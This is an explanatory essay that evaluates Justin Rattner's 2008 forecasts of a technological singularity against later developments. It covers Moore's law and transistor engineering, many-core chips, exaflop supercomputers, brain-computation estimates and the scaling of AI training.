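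In a 2009 interview, Rattner discussed sensors and chips in the brain that let people control artificial limbs by thought. He expected implanting them to become a "relatively routine procedure" within a few years. The technique works, but it has not become routine. In 2012 researchers in the BrainGate project reported that a paralysed woman had used such an implant to guide a robotic arm and drink from a bottle, which is probably the strongest evidence that he was right by then. But in September 2025 Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, counted only 12 people with its implant. Surgeons do routinely place electrodes in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, but they did so before Rattner's prediction, and those electrodes stimulate the brain rather than let patients control a device by thought.

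Robots have also been slow to become the companions he described, which Computerworld paraphrased as "not merely vacuum cleaners and toys." The home robot most people have encountered is still a vacuum cleaner. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid and planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned. The variety of ordinary homes has held robots back, and Herb's builders had correctly named it as their main problem.

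Rattner told Computerworld that programmable matter would become "everyday technology" within the next forty years, a period that ends in 2048. When asked whether it might take human form, he answered, "Why not?" In the same article, his colleague Jason Campbell estimated about ten years, a period that ended in 2018. Rattner also predicted that people would spend more of their lives in artificial worlds, and he pointed to Second Life and Lively, a virtual world Google had just launched, as early signs. Google closed Lively at the end of 2008.

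### Perception and reasoning

He did much better on machine perception. In the 2009 interview he expected machines to show "more and more human-like intelligence" in a growing number of areas, "particularly in the perceptual tasks". Three years later a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, cut the error rate in the leading image-recognition contest from about 26% to 15%. By 2015 such programs made slightly fewer mistakes on the contest's images than one trained person had. Herb's co-builder had worked on a self-driving car, and successors to that car are now in commercial service. In April 2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week.

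This happened differently from how the keynote suggested. The 2012 network learned from more than a million labelled photographs and ran on graphics processors, which Rattner had said were not a long-term solution. But he picked the right ability when the field had made little progress on it.

Machine reasoning has advanced further than Rattner was willing to predict. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. By late 2026 AI systems were solving research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and doing programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. In 2009 Rattner had qualified his forecast of human-like machines with "not to the extent of what humans can do today", which was too cautious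 for mathematics and programming. Of the 2008 wordings, the line in Intel's press release about machines overtaking humans in their ability to reason has held up best.

Whether machines have surpassed human intelligence depends on the standard, and Rattner never set one. They outperform nearly everyone at some kinds of reasoning but are still worse than a child at tidying an unfamiliar kitchen. If they must surpass humans at every intellectual activity, or at every human ability, the forecast remains undecided, with 24 years left until 2050.

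Rattner's claim about convergence has come true in one respect. He told the BBC that people and machines would get "so much better" at communicating, and users can now explain a task to a computer in plain speech and get a sensible reply. He had mainly expected this progress to come through sensors, gestures and thought, but it came through language.

Michael Malone, a technology columnist, objected in a September 2009 piece for ABC News that Rattner had "hedged and covered his bets about six different ways" and that headline writers had ignored it. Malone's count is about right, since Rattner's short statement includes "at some point", "assuming all kinds of advances and breakthroughs" and "not inconceivable", as well as limits on how capable the machines would be and in which areas. Malone even thought the forecast was conservative, given how fast computers were improving.

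However, he doubted that speed would be enough. He argued that computers had become millions of times more powerful yet were "no more intelligent than their predecessors", just faster and with more sophisticated software, and no more self-aware than a pocket calculator. He compared the search for thinking machines to the search for intelligent life in space, which nobody has found despite a convincing calculation that there should be plenty of it. Some unknown factor might be missing from both searches.

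Malone was wrong to treat better software as a detail, because better software, trained with far more computing power, made machines capable of reasoning. His own test also counts against him. He defined the singularity as the moment when computers "easily pass the Turing Test", in which a judge converses by text and has to tell the machine from the human. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version of this test with five-minute conversations. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play a human character. Five minutes is short, and the result depended on that instruction, but few people in 2009 would have expected faster hardware alone to produce it.

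Malone's point about awareness still holds, because passing for human in conversation doesn't show that a machine experiences anything. But Rattner wasn't forecasting awareness, and a machine could surpass people at reasoning without it. Malone opened his column with a similar hunch, that computers would think for us long before they thought like us.

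## Do trends in computing support his conclusion?

Rattner made his most direct argument from chip making in "Countdown to Singularity", a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Jose on 25 October 2008. According to Grossman, who covered the summit for the Guardian, Rattner asked whether Moore's law could keep up with Kurzweil's growth curves. He said that in one sense the law had "ended last year", when the standard transistor reached its limit, but that Intel's engineers had rescued it with new materials. Wood noted that Rattner expected further breakthroughs to sustain the law until at least 2020. Rattner concluded that the law's arc "brings the singularity ever closer."

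The argument goes like this:

1. Every chip technology reaches a physical limit.
2. Engineers have always found a new technology in time, and they will again.
3. Computing power therefore keeps doubling.
4. With enough computing power, machines come to match and then surpass human intelligence.

Rattner knew as much as anyone about replacing one chip technology with another. But neither account of the talk reports any argument from him that computing power leads to intelligence, and most critics attacked him or Kurzweil on that point.

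### New materials and new shapes

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on the gate allows or stops a current in the channel underneath. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. For decades engineers made this layer from silicon dioxide and thinned it with each generation, since a thinner layer gives the gate more control over the current. By the mid-2000s it was about five atoms thick, and electrons were leaking through it, wasting power and heating the chip.

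Intel's solution was the high-k/metal gate. The gate's control depends on k/d, where d is the thickness of the insulating layer and k measures how much charge the material lets the gate hold at a given voltage. Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9, and hafnium oxide has a k of roughly 20. A hafnium-based layer can therefore be about five times as thick without reducing the gate's control, and far fewer electrons get through. The new insulator worked poorly with the old silicon gate, so Intel switched to a metal gate. In a statement for Intel, Gordon Moore called this the biggest change in transistor technology since the late 1960s.

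The first processors with the new transistors went on sale in November 2007, which is why Rattner said "last year". Moore's law had ended only for the silicon gate, and the number of transistors kept rising on schedule. Rattner told ITBusiness.ca in 2007 that people had expected leakage to end the law four or five years earlier.

The next change was to the transistor's shape. In 2008 the channel lay flat in the silicon, with the gate on top. A tri-gate transistor raises the channel into a thin fin and wraps the gate around three sides of it, so it switches off more completely. In *Rattner talks about future transistor technology*, Smalley (2008) quotes Rattner calling the tri-gate design as important as high-k/metal gate. Moving the transistor to the surface would also let Intel try materials such as indium gallium arsenide, in which electrons move faster at lower voltages.

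All these devices are still CMOS and work by moving electric charge. Mike Garner told the keynote audience about possible successors to CMOS that use an electron's spin (a quantum property that can stand for 0 or 1), single molecules, carbon nanotubes, or logic with more than two states. He compared the search to the 1940s, when people were still trying to invent the transistor. His candid account weakens the case for forty years of doubling, because Intel had a plan for the next few generations but only a list of candidates after that.

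Rattner told ITBusiness.ca that the industry can never see more than about ten years ahead, but that once those years have passed it can see another ten. That had been true throughout his career. A forty-year forecast requires it to happen three more times, and the only reason to expect this is that it has happened before. He also said he didn't know whether switching from charge to spin would count as the end of Moore's law. The label matters little if computers keep getting faster, denser and more efficient, which was the test he preferred.

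### Many cores instead of faster ones

Extra transistors do not automatically make a computer faster. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) assumed that circuits would run twice as fast each time the number of transistors doubled, quadrupling computing power. By 2008 this was no longer happening. Rattner told ITBusiness.ca that Intel had begun talking in 2001 about a "power wall", beyond which faster processors would give off more heat than anyone could remove at a reasonable cost. Intel decided instead to build chips with multiple, more efficient cores.

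Rattner left this work out of the 2008 keynote, although it was central to his research programme. In *Justin Rattner Keynote* (Rattner, 2006), he had presented a chip with 80 simple cores as part of what Intel called terascale computing. Intel aimed for a trillion operations per second, a trillion bytes per second between processor and memory, and a trillion bits per second in and out of the chip. Intel's *Teraflops Research Chip Overview* gives the chip's measured speed and power at three settings. The last column is calculated from these figures.

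| Clock rate | Voltage | Power | Speed | Operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 GHz | 0.95 V | 62 W | 1.01 teraflops | 16 billion |
| 5.1 GHz | 1.2 V | 175 W | 1.63 teraflops | 9 billion |
| 5.7 GHz | 1.35 V | 265 W | 1.81 teraflops | 7 billion |

Running the chip 1.8 times as fast took 4.3 times the power. Switching power is roughly proportional to the clock rate times the square of the voltage, and a faster clock needs a higher voltage. Two of these chips at the slowest setting would outperform one at the fastest, on less than half the power.

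Intel pointed out that ASCI Red had needed 500 kilowatts to reach the same teraflop, about 8,000 times as much power as the new chip. The comparison overstates the new chip's advantage, because it did simpler arithmetic at lower precision. Intel had no plans to sell the chip.

More cores speed up a program only if its work can be divided among them. Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up from n cores is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n), where p is the share of the work that can run in parallel. If p is 95%, 80 cores make the program about 16 times as fast, and 160 cores only about 18 times. Many ordinary programs therefore gain little from another doubling of transistors. Training neural networks benefits greatly because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to divide among cores.

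Rattner was right that designs with many cores would spread, but Intel didn't profit much from them in high-performance computing. In June 2008, two months before the keynote, AMD began selling a $199 graphics card with a peak speed of one teraflop. Intel tried to make its own many-core graphics chip, Larrabee, but never released it as a graphics product. According to AnandTech's *The Larrabee Chapter Closes*, Intel dropped the graphics part by mid-2010 and turned the rest into Xeon Phi, a line of supercomputer processors. The last version of Xeon Phi had up to 72 cores and was optimised for deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Intel scheduled the final shipments for July 2020.

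### Forty years of doubling

Over 40 years, Moore's law implies growth of about a million-fold if each doubling takes two years, and about a hundred-million-fold if it takes 18 months. The first 18 years after the keynote are enough to see which doubling time was closer.

Intel (2007) announced processors with up to 820 million transistors in November 2007. Doubling every two years from there gives about 420 billion by November 2025. Nvidia's Blackwell, then the leading processor for AI, had 208 billion, about half as many. That is eight doublings in eighteen years instead of nine, or one every 27 months. The two processors are comparable in that each consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's next design, Rubin, presented in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors, which brings the average down to about 25 months per doubling. If 27 months proved typical, forty years would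 bring growth of about 225,000-fold, less than a quarter of the million.

Moore's law slowed but continued past 2020, as Rattner had said it would. Intel itself did much worse. It began selling processors made with its 14-nanometre process in 2014 and planned to follow with 10 nanometres about two years later, but didn't reach volume production until 2019. The Next Platform linked these "tremendous issues" to the end of Xeon Phi. At the summit, Rattner had credited the survival of Moore's law to the "smart people at Intel", but by the late 2010s the people sustaining it were mostly at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

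A longer-term objection is that such growth usually levels off. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a Stanford University student page, cites the physicist Theodore Modis, who argued that many trends that look exponential are S-curves. An S-curve follows dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where K is the ceiling. When N is only 1% of K, growth is 1% slower than a true exponential, so early data can't show whether there is a ceiling or where it is. Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. Rattner makes the same argument on a smaller scale, about successive chip technologies. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but processors still depend mainly on packing more transistors onto flat silicon.

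Rattner's claim about 20,000 years of progress in the next century also depends on a doubling, in this case of the pace of progress every decade. The total is 20,460 years if the first decade runs at twice today's pace, and half that, 10,230, if it runs at today's pace. Kurzweil must have meant the larger total, because he also expected a century of progress in 25 years, which matches a first decade at twice today's pace (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100). In *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), he put progress over the next 90 years at 10,000 years, which fits as well.

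Kurzweil's essay measures its 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. Rattner compared the coming century with "the next 20,000 years", which makes little sense, since progress would accelerate during those years too. The report on techpartner.news has "last 20,000 years", which makes the claim hundreds of times smaller, because by Kurzweil's reckoning the whole twentieth century amounted to only about 25 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and earlier centuries to far less.

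### How his other hardware forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors will still run on charge until at least 2020 | 2008 | Right, and they still do in 2026 |
| Intel will decide on tri-gate at 22 or, more likely, 16 nanometres | 2008 | Intel adopted it at 22, in processors sold from 2012 |
| Desktop processors will have 8, 12, maybe 16 cores, and high-end ones far more | 2007 | Right |
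| Silicon photonics will be on sale by 2010 or 2011 | 2007 | About five years late |
| Exaflop computers could be running in the second half of the 2010s | 2009 | Two to three years late |

Rattner's exaflop forecast was his most ambitious. *Intel CTO* quotes him as saying that such a machine would need a 500-megawatt nuclear power station, and that the industry would have to cut this to perhaps tens of megawatts. He said the date depended on government funding and added, "we just don't know how to get there."

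Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine to pass an exaflop on the TOP500 list in May 2022. It drew 21 megawatts, so Rattner was right about the power. Oak Ridge's previous machine, Summit, had passed a billion billion operations per second in 2018, within his period, but with lower-precision arithmetic. His forecast was good, given that he made it at least six years ahead, with the main engineering problem unsolved.

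Intel again fell behind the industry. Frontier used AMD processors. Intel's intended flagship was Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory. Feldman (2017), in *Intel Dumps Knights Hill, Future of Xeon Phi Product Line Uncertain*, reported that Intel was abandoning its next Xeon Phi for a new design aimed at exaflop machines. The first version of Aurora never appeared, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel throws in the towel on the processors* describes several years of delays. The rebuilt Aurora passed an exaflop in 2024.

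### From computing power to intelligence

One way to test the last part of the argument is to compare computers with Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives a similar figure of 10^16. Japan's K computer passed the lower figure in 2011, and China's Tianhe-2 passed the higher one in 2013. These machines were excellent at scientific simulation but were not intelligent.

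Kurzweil had allowed for this, since he called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" in his essay. He preferred to get the software by scanning a brain and copying its design. At the summit, IBM's Dharmendra Modha described a simulation on the scale of a rat's cortex, with 55 million neurons and 442 billion connections, which ran at a tenth of real speed. Wood reports that Modha expected to simulate a whole human brain at full speed by 2018. In 2012 Modha's group simulated a network with as many connections as Kurzweil attributed to the brain. However, it ran about 1,500 times too slowly, used highly simplified neurons and didn't think.

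The brain may also do much more computing than these estimates assume. In Zorpette and Horgan's report, the neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that genes and hormones take part, which could raise the total by many orders of magnitude. If so, exponential growth would eventually make up the difference, since correcting a thousand-fold error would take ten doublings, or twenty years at Moore's pace. But the calculation is useful only if computing power is what limits machine intelligence.

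Gordon Moore doubted the conclusion that others drew from his law. "I am a skeptic," he told IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, two months before Rattner's keynote. He didn't see how machines would match human abilities such as using the fingers, though he admitted that he didn't know why he felt this way. He allowed that machines might become "intellectually more capable than humans", which is what Rattner's definition of the singularity requires, so his doubt is a weak objection to machine intelligence, though a good one to capable robots. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more relevant objection in the same report, that processing power is "not a pixie dust" that solves every problem.

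At the summit, John Horgan named fusion, gene therapy, infectious disease, cancer and mental illness as fields where progress had been flat. Kurzweil replied that medicine would speed up as it became an information science. He had a good example in the human genome project, which according to Grossman had sequenced only 1% of the genome after seven years and still finished on time. If output doubles every year, going from 1% to 100% takes just under seven years.

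However, Kurzweil could calculate how many doublings were left in sequencing the genome because its length was known, and nobody can do the same for intelligence. Cures have also arrived far more slowly than the price of sequencing has fallen, which supports Horgan's view that tools can improve exponentially while the results people want from them improve slowly. His list is a little out of date, though. Regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023, which shows that a flat trend can start to rise.

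Grossman objected that computational power "is nothing without software", and that the singularity might be "an unfalsifiable matter of faith". The second objection applies to Rattner's statement that Moore's law brings the singularity "ever closer". He gave no date and no way to measure the distance, so any faster chip would seem to confirm the statement. But people could check his forecasts about transistors and exaflops, and find that some were late.

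Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* suggests that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's. If so, twenty doublings would make hardware about a million times more effective but improve software by only twenty equal steps.

### What larger training runs showed

The evidence since 2012 supports Rattner on the importance of computing power but gives Moore's law a smaller part than he did. The neural network that won the image-recognition contest that year, AlexNet, trained for five or six days on two graphics processors. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 language model, released in 2024, on 16,384 of them for about eleven weeks. The amount of computation rose from roughly 5 × 10^17 operations to 3.8 × 10^25, or about 80 million-fold, which breaks down approximately as follows:

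- 8,200 times as many processors
- 14 times as long
- 700 times as much useful work per processor per second

Transistors per processor rose only 27-fold, from 3 billion to 80 billion. Much of the rest of the 700-fold gain came from lower-precision arithmetic and specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. The largest factor came from buying more processors. That makes computing more plentiful but no cheaper, whereas Moore's law made it both more plentiful and cheaper. In his 2006 keynote Rattner said that a data centre of a million servers would need 500 megawatts and wasn't yet worth attempting. AI companies now build data centres that draw more power than that.

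More computation improved the models fairly predictably. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls in proportion to about C^−0.05, where C is the computation used to train it. Ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11%. These are sharply diminishing returns, much as Vinge had feared, but small reductions in error made the models much more capable. Pinker was right that computing power alone doesn't solve every problem, but it did more than he expected.

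Grossman was right about software. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, three times as fast as Moore's law. Advances in hardware and software also reinforced each other, since researchers needed large computers to find out which methods worked. Kurzweil had come close to anticipating language models in 2001, when he suggested that neural networks might learn by reading the world's books. Rattner didn't mention the idea in his keynote, though it would have explained how better chips could lead to machine intelligence.

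In IEEE Spectrum's report, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks set four goals for a machine with general intelligence: to recognise objects like a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, handle things like a six-year-old and understand people like an eight-year-old. He thought it might take ten years or a hundred. Large training runs have achieved the goals for objects and language and made a good start on understanding people. They have helped least with manual dexterity, and Moore's doubts about fingers still look sound.
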